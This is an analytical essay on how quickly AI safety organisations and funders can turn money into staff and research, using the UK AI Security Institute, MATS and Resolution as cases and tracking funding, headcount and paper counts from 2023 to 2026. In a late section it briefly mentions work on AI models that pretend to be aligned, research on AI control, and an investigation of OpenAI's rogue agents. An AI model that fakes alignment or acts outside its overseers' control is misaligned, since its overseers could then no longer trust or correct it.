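A new organisation needs a founder, a legal home and a first grant. It then has to hire staff, set up management and operations, and produce something that other people can use. If that goes well, it has to grow past the size its founders can manage themselves. Some of these stages can overlap, so the invented figures below count only the months each one adds to the total.

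| Stage | Ordinary pace (illustrative) | With ample money (illustrative) | What money can't speed up much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a founder | 6 months | 5 months | Suitable people have other commitments |
| Legal set-up and first grant | 4 months | 1 month | Extra checks on some recipients |
| First hires | 6 months | 4 months | Notice periods, moves and visas |
| Management and operations | 2 months | 1 month | Learning to work together |
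| First result | 9 months | 7 months | Thinking, and experiments that depend on earlier ones |
| Growth past what the founders can manage | 12 months | 10 months | Turning researchers into managers |

On these numbers, an organisation produces its first result after 27 months at the ordinary pace and after 18 months with ample money. If transformative AI is three years away, the one with ample money has 18 months to do useful work after its first result, instead of nine. Paperwork and approval account for a third of the time saved.

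Funders can nearly eliminate the delay from setting up a legal entity. Coefficient Giving is willing to make early grants to people who haven't set one up. For larger sums, it accepts a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and administers money for a project. Grants to recipients outside the United States can take longer, and grants to for-profit companies also take longer.

Hiring is harder to speed up, even for fairly junior jobs. MATS's *Operations Generalist (Berkeley)* (2026), an advertisement for operations staff that required no particular degree, gave priority to people who applied by 30 September and listed expected start dates from 15 October to 14 December. The hiring process included a call, a paid two-hour test, one or two interviews and reference checks. Senior researchers would usually take longer to hire, because they have projects to hand over and may have to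 move countries.

An organisation can gain some management experience by hiring people who have been through rapid growth before. Coefficient Giving's new head of people, for example, had helped GiveDirectly grow from 250 to 950 staff (*2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). Such people are in demand, though. The Cooperative AI Foundation recruited its chief executive from the UK AI Security Institute, where she had spent two years helping the leadership manage its expansion (Fernández Ashman, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, 2026).

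### The UK AI Security Institute

In June 2023 the British government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead a new AI taskforce. The taskforce started with £100 million and the same kind of delegated authority as the country's Covid vaccine taskforce, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Its parent department had about 1,500 civil servants, but only one, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. He had paused a PhD to join in April.

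Eleven weeks after the start, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of experience between them. Hogarth (2023) put the figure at 150 years by the end of October. These totals don't show how many researchers there were, since five senior people can have as many years of experience as twenty recent graduates. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* gives a headcount of over 30 technical researchers by May 2024.

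The taskforce became a permanent institute in November 2023. It tested an unreleased model early in 2024, and in May it published its first technical results and released Inspect, free software for testing AI models. So it took about 11 months to go from one researcher to published results and a tool others could use.

By spring 2026 the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT, its parent department. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts total staff at roughly 100, but Fernández Ashman describes growth from dozens to hundreds, so the newspaper's figure most likely covers only technical staff. Growing from 30 to 100 technical staff in about two years means slightly less than doubling each year.

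Hiring, rather than money, limited the taskforce in its first year. Its hardest problem was persuading leading researchers to join when it couldn't match company pay, as Computer Weekly reported at the time. Apart from senior leaders, staff can now earn at most £145,000, according to The New York Times. At that rate, 30 researchers would cost £4.4 million a year in salaries, or less than 5% of the initial £100 million. Even after paying for computing and other staff, the taskforce could clearly have paid many more researchers than it found.

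Instead, the taskforce had the standing of a government. Leading AI companies had promised it deep access to their models before it had much of a team. Its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its first director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's office and had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team, so the researchers didn't have to work out how to get things done in Whitehall. The taskforce also borrowed capacity from other organisations. By October 2023 it had 11 partners, including ARC Evals (later METR), and two founders of a partner nonprofit had agreed to join on secondment.

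A philanthropist can't buy most of this. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Six days is a fair measure of how quickly an established institution can take on new work, but building the institute had taken almost three years. The institute still has no regulatory power, and AI companies don't tell it how they train their best models.

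The AI Security Institute now has £66 million a year, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it another £120 million in October. Spread over four years, that would raise its annual budget by about 45%.

### MATS

MATS succeeded much more slowly. Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, but MATS counts its fellows from 2021. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff to run it. By summer 2025 the cohort had grown to 98, roughly doubling every year for four years. MATS now has a few dozen full-time staff and runs several cohorts a year.

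By September 2026, MATS had trained over 630 researchers, who had produced more than 215 papers. An interview for The Cognitive Revolution in January reported 446 alumni. If both counts use the same definition, MATS trained nearly 30% of its alumni in the first nine months of 2026.

The $250,000 grant had a very large return, but most of it came in years five to seven. A funder with a three-year deadline in 2019 would have judged the grant much less favourably, because by 2022 it would have paid for the earliest cohorts, whose members had only just started their careers.

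More money would probably have made MATS grow somewhat faster, since it had no full-time staff and could have hired some. But few experienced researchers were available as mentors, and Coefficient Giving recalls that a lack of talent and strategic clarity held back its early work on AI safety. A programme that starts today has far more mentors and applicants to draw on, so it could presumably reach 100 fellows in less than four years.

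### Resolution

Resolution started with much more money than MATS and, more importantly, with much more experienced people. Its co-founder Geoffrey Irving had been chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Other founders came from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how neural networks learn. The two groups had already worked together, and researchers from both joined Resolution, so the founders came together and made their first hires much faster than strangers would have.

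Resolution dates from June 2026 and announced its grant in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base grant and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing it needs. This arrangement is sensible for a young organisation because Resolution can plan for rapid growth, and Coefficient Giving keeps part of the money if the growth doesn't happen.

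At the assumed $300,000 per full-time equivalent, a staff of 80 would cost $24 million a year, and the base grant alone would cover that for four and a half years. The true figure may be closer to $500,000, since Resolution promises pay well above nonprofit norms, and at that rate the grant would last 2.7 years. Either way, Resolution would have room to spend a lot on computing. It wants to automate much of its research, and it argues that its theoretical work makes this safer because a proof can catch errors that an experiment would miss.

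Resolution doesn't seem to have published a headcount, so it is hard to tell how far its hiring has got. A vacancy summary on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* described an organisation growing to more than 60 staff in six months, which would be far ahead of the launch plan, but the summary deserves little weight because an AI system wrote it. Effective Altruism also listed a philosophy research post with a deadline of 30 September, so Resolution was still recruiting researchers three months after it began.

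Resolution is building its management at the same time. Its co-founder, Alex Holness-Tofts, offers to mentor people on several projects listed in MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*, including a management playbook for researchers new to leading teams and a better system for allocating computing resources. Most fast-growing research groups need such a playbook, but few write one in their first year.

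It is too early to judge the research. Irving told 80,000 Hours that some important problems might be solved within six months to a year if they mainly need the right definitions, but that the work could take decades if they need a lot of deep new theory. More money would let Resolution test more ideas at once, but it can't change how much new theory the problems need.

Resolution also adds fewer people to the field than it employs, because its founders already worked on AI safety. If half of a staff of 60 came from other safety organisations, the field would gain 30 people, plus whatever more the 30 who moved achieve by working together. The UK institute has to replace some of its senior researchers. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced people who could found other organisations. It doesn't plan to hire researchers who need much mentoring, so it won't quickly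 train replacements.

### Slower growth and closure

Two of these three cases are among the field's largest successes, and the third, Resolution, is its largest bet, so a funder who looked only at them would expect too much. The American counterpart of the UK institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was already operating in April 2024, when the two governments agreed to test models together. It will get about $10 million this year, according to The New York Times, while the British institute's £66 million is worth about $88 million. Being part of a government doesn't guarantee growth, but the American government chose not to spend more, so this case doesn't show how fast the centre would have grown with a bigger budget.

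Money couldn't save Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the first academic groups to study the risks of advanced AI. It was founded in 2005 and closed in April 2024. According to the closing notice on its website, the university's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. A university or other host can save a new group months of legal and administrative work, but it can also stop the group from growing, however much donors are willing to give.

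Other organisations, such as FAR.AI, take a middle path. FAR.AI started in 2022 and later raised over $30 million from several funders, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Small projects that close after a year rarely publish anything about it, so nobody knows the failure rate for AI safety organisations.

### Enlarging an organisation that already works

An existing organisation already has a legal entity, managers, a reputation and some idea of which projects are worth doing. Redwood Research and Epoch AI, for example, are both using large new grants to expand. Existing organisations are the obvious place for a funder in a hurry to start, but the extra output still comes later than the extra spending.

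Suppose an organisation has 20 experienced researchers, and its new researchers all start on the first day. During the first year, each new researcher does half as much useful work as an experienced one and takes up a quarter of an experienced colleague's time. By the second year, the new researchers are as productive as everyone else.

| Staff after hiring (illustrative) | Useful work in the first year | Useful work in the second year |
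|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 person-years | 20 person-years |
| 30 | 22.5 | 30 |
| 40 | 25 | 40 |
| 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 100 | 40 | 100 |

Tripling a staff of 20 triples the salary bill at once but raises output by only half in the first year. Over two years, the larger organisation does 90 person-years of work instead of 40, or 2.25 times as much for three times the cost. If it grew to 100 staff instead, the original 20 would spend the whole first year training new people. A funder who expects transformative AI within 12 months might still pay for some expansion, but each extra salary would buy very little work.

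The table is also optimistic, because it is based on experienced staff actually spending the time on training. If they are busy with their own papers, output looks better for a few months. Then new people repeat work that someone else has done, run experiments that can't answer the question, or build on a mistake that a supervisor would have caught in a week. An organisation that audits AI companies could lose trust that took years to earn if it published one badly checked report. Nobody seems to have measured this in AI safety organisations, so the point at which quality starts to fall is a matter of judgement.

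A funder can look for warning signs before renewing a large grant. If an organisation triples its staff in a year, two-thirds of them have been there for less than a year. That is manageable if most of the new staff have run projects elsewhere, but risky if most have just finished a fellowship. The funder can also ask how many people report to each manager and how long finished work waits for review.

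Resolution will divide its work among a handful of research directors, who will have wide freedom over direction, hiring and culture in their own areas and will share computing, security and engineering. With five directors, a staff of 60 would mean 12 people each, about as many as in a small nonprofit. A staff of 80 would mean 16 each, and the directors would need deputies. This structure lets the organisation grow larger before the founders can't manage everyone, but it still has to find or train more managers within about two years.

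### Starting something new

An existing organisation can put new staff to work sooner, but starting a new one can be worth the delay if nobody is doing the job or the organisation best placed to do it has a conflict of interest. Resolution considered joining an AI company, which would have provided models and security, but it wanted to be free to say publicly if it found that alignment was harder than the companies hoped. It also thought that safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few approaches.

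Resolution chose to be large to avoid problems that many small groups share. AI companies may not give their newest models to an organisation with weak security, and good security is expensive for a team of five. Groups that work separately might exchange ideas only every six months, which leaves very few exchanges if superintelligence is a few years away. But people who all work together may drift towards the same ideas, as Resolution believes has happened at the AI companies.

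In March, Coefficient Giving expected some of its teams to concentrate on founding organisations that could grow substantially in 2027 and 2028, although this takes more staff time per dollar at first. It was therefore allowing one to two years between the early work and a large increase in capacity.

This example uses invented numbers to compare expanding an existing organisation with starting a new one. An existing organisation that grows from 20 to 40 people, as in the table above, does 5 extra person-years of work in the first year and 20 in each later year, which adds up to 25 over two years and 85 over five. Suppose a new organisation does no useful work in its first year, then 5, 15, 40 and 80 person-years in the next four. Its total is 5 after two years and 140 after five. If half of all new organisations fail early, the five-year average falls to about 70, compared with 85 for the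 expansion. A new organisation that succeeded would also have cost more, because it would have employed more people by then.

With a two-year deadline, expanding an existing organisation is much better than starting new ones under almost any plausible assumptions. With five years, the better choice depends on how many new organisations survive and whether the existing one could have kept growing. A funder who is unsure about timelines has a good reason to do both.

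A new team can also start inside an existing organisation, a compromise that deserves more attention. Coefficient Giving accepts proposals for such teams, and advises would-be founders to talk first to people already working on their problem. The team gets payroll, an office and introductions from the start, and can leave later if it outgrows its host. The Oxford institute's fate is a reason to agree in advance on who controls hiring and fundraising.

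### Project Tailwind and the supply of founders

*Project Tailwind*, the call for founders that Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026, compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have bodies to investigate accidents, regulate trials and audit accounts. AI has few such bodies, and Coefficient Giving believes the main thing missing is people to start them. It is also holding pitch days and workshops with other organisations to find these founders.

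The funding comes in three sizes:

| Type of grant | Amount | Usual period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–2 million | 9–18 months | Test an idea and find a team |
| Seed | $2–20 million | 18–36 months | Launch the organisation and grow |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Not fixed | Back an outstanding founding team, or expand a proven organisation |

A founder who used all of a pre-seed grant and then all of a seed grant would finish 2.25 to 4.5 years after the first payment. For a first grant in December 2026, that means between March 2029 and June 2031. If the idea is going well, Coefficient Giving lets founders apply for seed funding after three months, without waiting for the first grant to run out. This is probably the scheme's most useful feature for anyone who expects transformative AI soon.

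Salaries can be competitive, and a candidate doesn't need every skill. Coefficient Giving would be interested in machine-learning researchers, but also in someone who has built secure software, audited companies or run a large event. According to its head of AI safety and biosecurity grants, it also thinks many people at leading AI companies could achieve more by starting their own projects, though it doesn't estimate how many.

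The evidence that founders are scarce is anecdotal, and most of it comes from people who are recruiting them. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser described headhunting project founders as part of a grantmaker's job. Alexander Berger recalls in his letter that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants were far above its funding bar once somebody had recruited a founder, as would be expected if good founders were rarer than money. Resolution lists experienced founding researchers among the field's bottlenecks. All three could be right, and they see more of the field than most people do, but none of them says how many good ideas failed for lack of a founder.

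There is, however, a steady supply of people willing to start small organisations. A single winter cohort at one incubator produced 11 new AI safety organisations, listed in Catalyze's *Introducing 11 new AI safety organizations*. They included groups working on automated safety research and on whether AI agents stay safe when they run for days. MATS reports that 10% of its fellows have co-founded organisations, which would be roughly 45 to 63 people in five years, depending on whether the figure includes this year's fellows.

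The main shortage is probably of people who could responsibly run a $20 million organisation within a year or two. Training may have contributed to it. MATS distinguishes "Connectors", who define new research directions and often found organisations, from "Iterators", who develop existing directions through experiments. According to The Cognitive Revolution, employers have historically wanted Iterators most, although this is starting to change. A field that mostly hired people to carry out experiments would have few who had raised money, chosen a strategy and managed a team.

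The supply may also improve without Tailwind's help. Once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares, some will no longer need a salary. A few might start safety organisations, perhaps with their own money. Others will retire or start companies, and nobody can predict the proportions.

Coefficient Giving could use Tailwind to produce the first decent data on whether founders are scarce by recording why it rejected each serious proposal. If most rejected proposals had a good plan but a weak founder, the case for scarcity would be much stronger. If most had a capable founder but an unconvincing plan, funders should pay more people to develop ideas. The call is only three months old, so even its first successes will have few results before late 2027.

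The table below draws on the records of the UK institute and MATS and on Resolution's plans. The remaining entries are rough judgements that assume the work goes fairly well.

| Route | Within one year | Within two years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging a well-run organisation | A modest increase in output while new staff learn | Most of the new staff fully productive | Several times the original size, if management keeps up |
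| A new team inside an existing organisation | A small team and perhaps a first result | Regular results | A large programme or an independent organisation |
| A new organisation made up of experienced teams, like Resolution | Results from work the teams had already begun | 40–80 staff | A major research centre, or good evidence that its approach doesn't work |
| A government institute with strong political support, like the UK's | About 30 researchers, first published tests and a public tool | Regular tests of new models | Over 100 technical staff, reached within three years |
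| A new organisation with a first-time founder | A plan, a legal home and a few staff | First useful results | A few large organisations, with many others small or closed |
| A small training programme, like MATS | Preparation, or a pilot | A first handful of fellows | Cohorts approaching 100, and early alumni who can mentor or found organisations |

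## How fast money was absorbed from 2023 to 2026

In August 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety work, slightly more than in all of 2025. The number of people in the field was probably growing by 25–40% a year. Commitments alone are a poor measure of absorption, so it helps to compare them with what grantees spent, how many people they employed and what those people produced.

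### Money committed

Little data is available for 2023. Coefficient Giving's published series start in 2024, and the largest clear commitment in 2023 was the £100 million that the British government gave its AI taskforce. Donors had given only around $9 million in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*.

Coefficient Giving's growth since 2024 depends on which series one uses:

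| Series | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety team | $46m | $157m | – |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168m | $351m | over $1bn expected |
| AI safety as 80,000 Hours counts it | – | over $400m | over $1bn planned |

The technical team's figures come from Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter and cover more than 200 grants in 2025. The wider series also includes grants from other teams, which pay for fellowships, courses and career support. A grant to MATS would therefore presumably raise the wider total but not the technical team's. Coefficient Giving's description of the wider series doesn't mention AI policy, which has its own team. That may be why 80,000 Hours gives a higher figure for 2025.

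Sources differ even on the technical team's total for 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, written before the organisation changed its name, put it at roughly $50 million, but a staff member later gave $40 million. On any of these figures, the team's giving grew three- to fourfold in a year.

An analysis of public 2024 grant records in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* found $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy as a whole, much less than the $168 million the organisation now reports. Open Philanthropy explained that its grants database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. This accounts for only part of the gap, because those donors supplied only about 15% of its funds that year. The rest presumably comes from a narrower definition of AI safety.

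The same analysis found $47.6 million from funders other than Open Philanthropy in 2024. The largest were the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $13.2 million, a programme at the US National Science Foundation with $10 million, and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants with $9.9 million. Using Open Philanthropy's own figure for its funding would raise the 2024 total from $111 million to about $216 million. The analysis doesn't count the UK AI Security Institute, whose current budget of £66 million a year is larger than the $47.6 million from all those other funders combined.

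Other funders have grown quickly too. Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, according to Manifund. The running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Macroscopic Ventures, which makes grants and investments, planned to donate $100 million this year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $20–40 million, but its judges recommended $63 million.

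Longview probably gave a little under $30 million in 2024, which brings that year's total to roughly $245 million. The 13 funders in Manifund's November bulletin expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026. Commitments therefore rose about sevenfold in two years, though the 2026 figure includes some money twice and covers a somewhat different set of funders.

Some of the 2026 figures are inconsistent. TNW reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion across all causes, including $1 billion to global health charities. That health money, plus over $1 billion for AI safety and more than $150 million for biosecurity, already exceeds $2 billion before counting farm animals or other causes. Perhaps some of the health money belongs to a later year, or the AI total includes money from other donors. The AI safety figure could be off by a good deal without changing the trend.

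### The March 2026 warning

Alexander Berger warned in the March letter that Coefficient Giving's AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026". He would rather give up some growth in 2026 than neglect creating new grantees that could use more money later.

By May, Luke Muehlhauser expected about $1 billion of AI grants from Good Ventures alone (*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). The September statement confirmed that the organisation was on track for more than $1 billion, at least 2.8 times the 2025 total.

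Berger had described a possibility, so this wasn't exactly a failed forecast. But even Berger, who had perhaps the best view of the largest funder, could not tell in March whether its AI giving would stay roughly flat or nearly triple. Outside estimates of what the whole field can absorb next year deserve at least as much doubt.

The supply of good projects is very unlikely to have tripled between March and September. The changes in those months were mostly on the funder's side. It simplified approval, made much larger grants, and believed more strongly that transformative AI might be close. The head of its AI and biosecurity work wrote that rapid progress in AI, AI companies' revenue growth and daily use of the tools had all led them to expect transformative AI sooner.

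Coefficient Giving is also deliberately spending early. It expects new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them. It also argues that money received today is worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. The policy is sensible, but it means committing money well before anyone can use it.

The jump from $351 million to over $1 billion shows that a determined funder can commit money much faster than it expected to. It is weaker evidence about how much money the field can absorb, because that depends on how good the additional work turns out to be. Coefficient Giving says it still turns down many good proposals, but it hasn't published how its funding bar for AI safety changed during the year.

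### What multi-year grants do to the totals

Because funders usually record the whole of a multi-year grant when they approve it, dividing three recent grants by their length gives a better idea of what the recipients can spend each year:

| Grantee | Commitment | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | over $70m | 2 years | over $35m |
| Epoch AI | $68m | 3 years | $22.7m |
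| FAR.AI | $28.7m | 3 years | $9.6m |
| Total | about $167m | | about $67m |

Counting all three in the year of approval would overstate a year's spending by a factor of 2.5. Even $67 million is probably too high for the first year, because organisations spend less while they are still hiring.

Epoch's grant looks like ordinary expansion. Coefficient Giving says the $68 million is more than double its support over the previous four years, so its annual support rises from less than $8.5 million to $22.7 million. Epoch had about 25 people in late 2025 and is roughly tripling its capacity, which would bring it to about 75. The grant would then provide almost exactly the $300,000 per person a year assumed in earlier examples.

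Similarly, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes a plan, dated January 2026, for FAR.AI to grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers within a year. For 30 researchers, $9.6 million a year is about $320,000 each, though some of FAR.AI's income has to cover fellowships, a policy research team and more frequent workshops.

Redwood's new grant is harder to explain by hiring. At $300,000 per person, $35 million a year would employ about 117 people, but a September 2025 count found only ten at Redwood. Even if that count was too low, much of the money is probably for computing, higher pay or growth that hasn't happened yet. Redwood had received $36.6 million in November 2025, less than a year before Coefficient Giving announced the new grant. If some of that earlier money was still unspent, Redwood has even more to use.

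The same correction applies to Coefficient Giving's whole AI safety portfolio. Suppose the average grant lasts two years, starts in the middle of the year and pays for work at a steady rate. A quarter of each year's commitments then turns into spending in the same year, half in the next and a quarter in the year after. For 2026 that gives:

0.25 × $1,000m + 0.5 × $351m + 0.25 × $168m ≈ $470m

If grants last three years on average, grantees would spend about $360 million this year, less than half of the headline figure. This assumes $120 million of commitments in 2023, which is a guess. Actual spending may be lower, since more than a third of this year's expected commitments came in August.

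On the two-year assumption, about $840 million of existing commitments would remain unspent at the end of 2026. Grantees could spend nearly $590 million in 2027 even if Coefficient Giving approved nothing new. It won't be clear until at least 2027 whether the field has absorbed the 2026 money.

### People

In September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. His 2022 estimate was about 400.

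McAleese listed the organisations he could find, around 70 technical and nearly 50 others, with the year each was founded. He used their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work to make an informed guess at how many people each employed on AI safety. Fitting curves to the results gave growth of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest, or 25% overall. The 25% that Ryan Kidd of MATS cited may well be the same estimate, since Kidd supplied some of McAleese's data.

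The growth rates are too low because McAleese assumed that each organisation had always had its current number of staff. He counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2025, for example, so the model also places 30 there in 2010, when the company had only just started. The measured growth therefore comes entirely from the founding of new organisations and leaves out growth within existing ones.

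Comparing his 2022 and 2025 totals directly gives growth of 40% a year, which is probably too high because the later list includes organisations that the earlier one missed. True growth was most likely between 25% and 40% a year. At those rates, the 2025 total of 1,100 implies 560–710 people in 2023 and roughly 1,400–1,500 now.

The total of 1,100 may also be too low. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Many university researchers do the same work without using the label, and the list left out several Chinese institutes. McAleese listed 10 technical staff at the researcher's own centre, which had about 18. He accepted the main point. His figures of 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI also look small.

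Another reader noticed that each new version of the estimate had raised the numbers for past years. If the current figure is too low by as much as the earlier ones were, the true total in 2025 was 50–100% higher, or 1,650–2,200 people.

Other errors inflate the count. The technical list included one organisation twice, and McAleese credited a Cambridge centre with 25 people, though one of its members thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. These errors are small compared with the omission of academics. But undercounting the total doesn't necessarily mean underestimating growth. If the list misses the same share of the field every year, the growth rate is still right. It is too low only if the missing people are increasing faster than the rest, as they may be in universities.

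### Papers

Research output seems to have grown much faster than the number of people. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted AI safety papers at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 160 | 580 | 1,282 |
| All papers | 10,736 | 14,513 | 20,160 |
| Safety share | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers at the conferences increased eightfold in two years. The conferences nearly doubled in size, so the share of safety papers roughly quadrupled.

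The study counted safety papers as a step towards measuring its main subject, how little safety research deals with racism. It used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 for possible safety papers, then kept those in which safety was a main aim. It defined safety research fairly narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems, and excluded ordinary reliability research.

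AI models sometimes disagreed about which papers to keep. A second model gave the same answer as the first in 85% of cases at the later stage, but most candidates passed that stage, so the two would often have agreed by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect. One of the researchers reviewed 34 of the disagreements and sided with the first model in 29. Errors of this size could change the yearly totals somewhat, but they couldn't produce an eightfold rise.

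It is much less clear whether AI safety funding caused the rise. Dividing the papers by McAleese's technical headcount gives about 0.4 papers per person in 2023 and 2.1 in 2025. Researchers didn't become five times as productive in two years, and most papers have several authors. So many papers must come from people outside the headcount, such as university groups that moved into a popular subject or began to describe existing work as safety research.

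The timing doesn't fit a funding explanation either. Researchers usually finish a conference paper several months before the conference, and start it well before that. Many papers accepted in 2025 were therefore under way before the technical team's grants reached $157 million. Most of the work funded by the 2026 commitments will appear in 2027 or later.

The number of papers is also a weak measure of useful work. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers. Over all six years, Silva found only 28 papers whose main subject was AI control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Two of those were about control, which means keeping an AI system safe even if it is trying to cause harm.

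Redwood receives tens of millions of dollars, largely for work on AI control and on models that pretend to be aligned. Either the field hardly works on some of the risks that worry its funders most, or much of that work appears outside the main programmes of these conferences. The second explanation probably matters more, because safety nonprofits often publish reports on their own websites. A count like this would also not include Redwood's investigation of OpenAI's rogue agents, a new law, or a security improvement inside an AI company.

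### Did the value of each dollar hold steady?

In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025), Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on the technical team, wrote that the team had tripled its grants and thought the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If that is right, the team funded about three times as many excellent projects as well as three times as many marginal ones, and the field had a lot of unused capacity in 2025.

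The post advertised jobs on the team, which then had only three grant investigators. Mendel published it in November 2025, when many of that year's grants were a few months old. So the team must have been comparing what it expected from the new grants, rather than their results, with what it expected, or had begun to see, from the old ones.

Those expectations rarely come from calculation. 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, says that AI safety grantmakers mostly use personal rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. Experienced people can make good decisions this way, but they would struggle to notice if the average grant became 15% worse. Julian Hazell comments in *What’s the case for hiring more grantmakers* that funders now investigate less rigorously than they did a year earlier, which would make such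 a decline even harder to notice.

Mendel describes how the researcher Jason Gross asked for $10,000 to pay for the computing in one experiment. Mendel encouraged bigger plans, and after several conversations Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, received $1 million. They founded Theorem, a company that works on proving mathematically that software behaves as intended. Theorem later raised money at one of the highest valuations in its start-up class. Gross and Agrawal say they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant.

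This shows that a grantmaker can turn a small request into one a hundred times larger, and that investors liked the result. It doesn't show how much Theorem has reduced the risk from AI, and an author who wants to recruit grantmakers is likely to choose a success. A colleague at Coefficient Giving gave a better argument for the claim: without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and worse grants for interpretability and theory, because nobody else on it knew those subjects as well. If each new grantmaker opens up a subject the team had neglected, the team can triple its budget without going three times as far down the same list of proposals.

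The weak starting point also makes the claim more believable. Open Philanthropy admitted that it had spent too slowly on technical work in 2024. It had failed to hire someone senior from outside for the team, and it was slow to see that better AI models were making safety research more productive because it had been disappointed by its earlier grants. About half of the year's technical money went to one type of project, benchmarks for AI agents. A funder that has been spending too little probably has a backlog of good projects, and can expand quickly without lowering quality until the backlog runs out.

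Better AI models may also hide diminishing returns. If the same experiment became 40% more useful between 2024 and 2025 because there were more capable models to study, while a larger budget made the average grant 30% worse, the two effects would nearly cancel out. The team would correctly report steady value per dollar, although it would have risen if the budget hadn't grown.

Taken literally, the claim implies very mild diminishing returns. If useful work grew only with the square root of the team's spending, multiplying the budget by 3.4 would lower the average value of a dollar by 46%. If it grew with spending to the power of 0.9, the fall would be 12%. The staff would probably have noticed a 46% fall but could easily have missed a 12% one. But this evidence comes from one small team catching up, so it is only weak evidence about whether the entire field could triple its spending again.

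People also disagree about what counts as impact. One critic, who had three calls with Coefficient Giving after criticising it publicly, replied to Mendel that most of its grantmakers lack a detailed technical understanding of the hardest parts of alignment. The critic guessed that adding one person with that understanding could roughly double the amount of well-directed money. On that view, value per dollar may well have stayed the same, but at a lower level than the team believes.

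Coefficient Giving has some of the data for a better test, because its grantmakers often predict the main outcomes of grants they approve and check the predictions later. It could use the same questions to compare how the 2024 and 2025 grants did two years after each began. It could also give outside reviewers a mix of proposals from the two years, with the dates removed, and ask which they would have funded.

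The comparison should focus on typical and marginal grants, because a few great successes would dominate an average. Suppose one grant in 50 is an outstanding success. A year with 200 grants would have about four, and a year with 67 would have one or two. Even if its grants were just as good, the year with 67 would have a 26% chance of having none, and its low average could then be mistaken for a sign of poor management.

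### Why money grew faster than the number of people

From 2025 to 2026, Coefficient Giving's commitments nearly tripled while the number of people in the field grew by perhaps 25–40%. The main series look like this, with rough calculations in the second and third rows:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's commitments | – | $168m | $351m | over $1bn |
| Grantees' spending from its commitments | – | – | about $200m | about $470m |
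| Full-time equivalents in the field | 560–710 | 790–880 | 1,100 | 1,400–1,500 |
| Safety papers at ten conferences | 160 | 580 | 1,282 | – |

Unspent balances account for the largest part of the gap. Commitments rose by about $650 million between 2025 and 2026, but under the two-year assumption, grantees' spending rose by only $270 million. The other $380 million is for later years.

Money may be useful even before it is spent, because an organisation with two years of funding can offer longer contracts and survive a bad year. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and noted that several major AI safety donors probably have much of their wealth tied to AI. One commenter thought the chance was at least 10%. If that happened, organisations that already had multi-year grants could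 keep their staff while funders worked out what they could afford.

New staff account for less than half of the remaining $270 million. If the field gained 275–440 people in 2026 at $300,000 each, paying for all of them would cost Coefficient Giving about $80–130 million. Its actual share is smaller because AI companies and governments pay for many of them.

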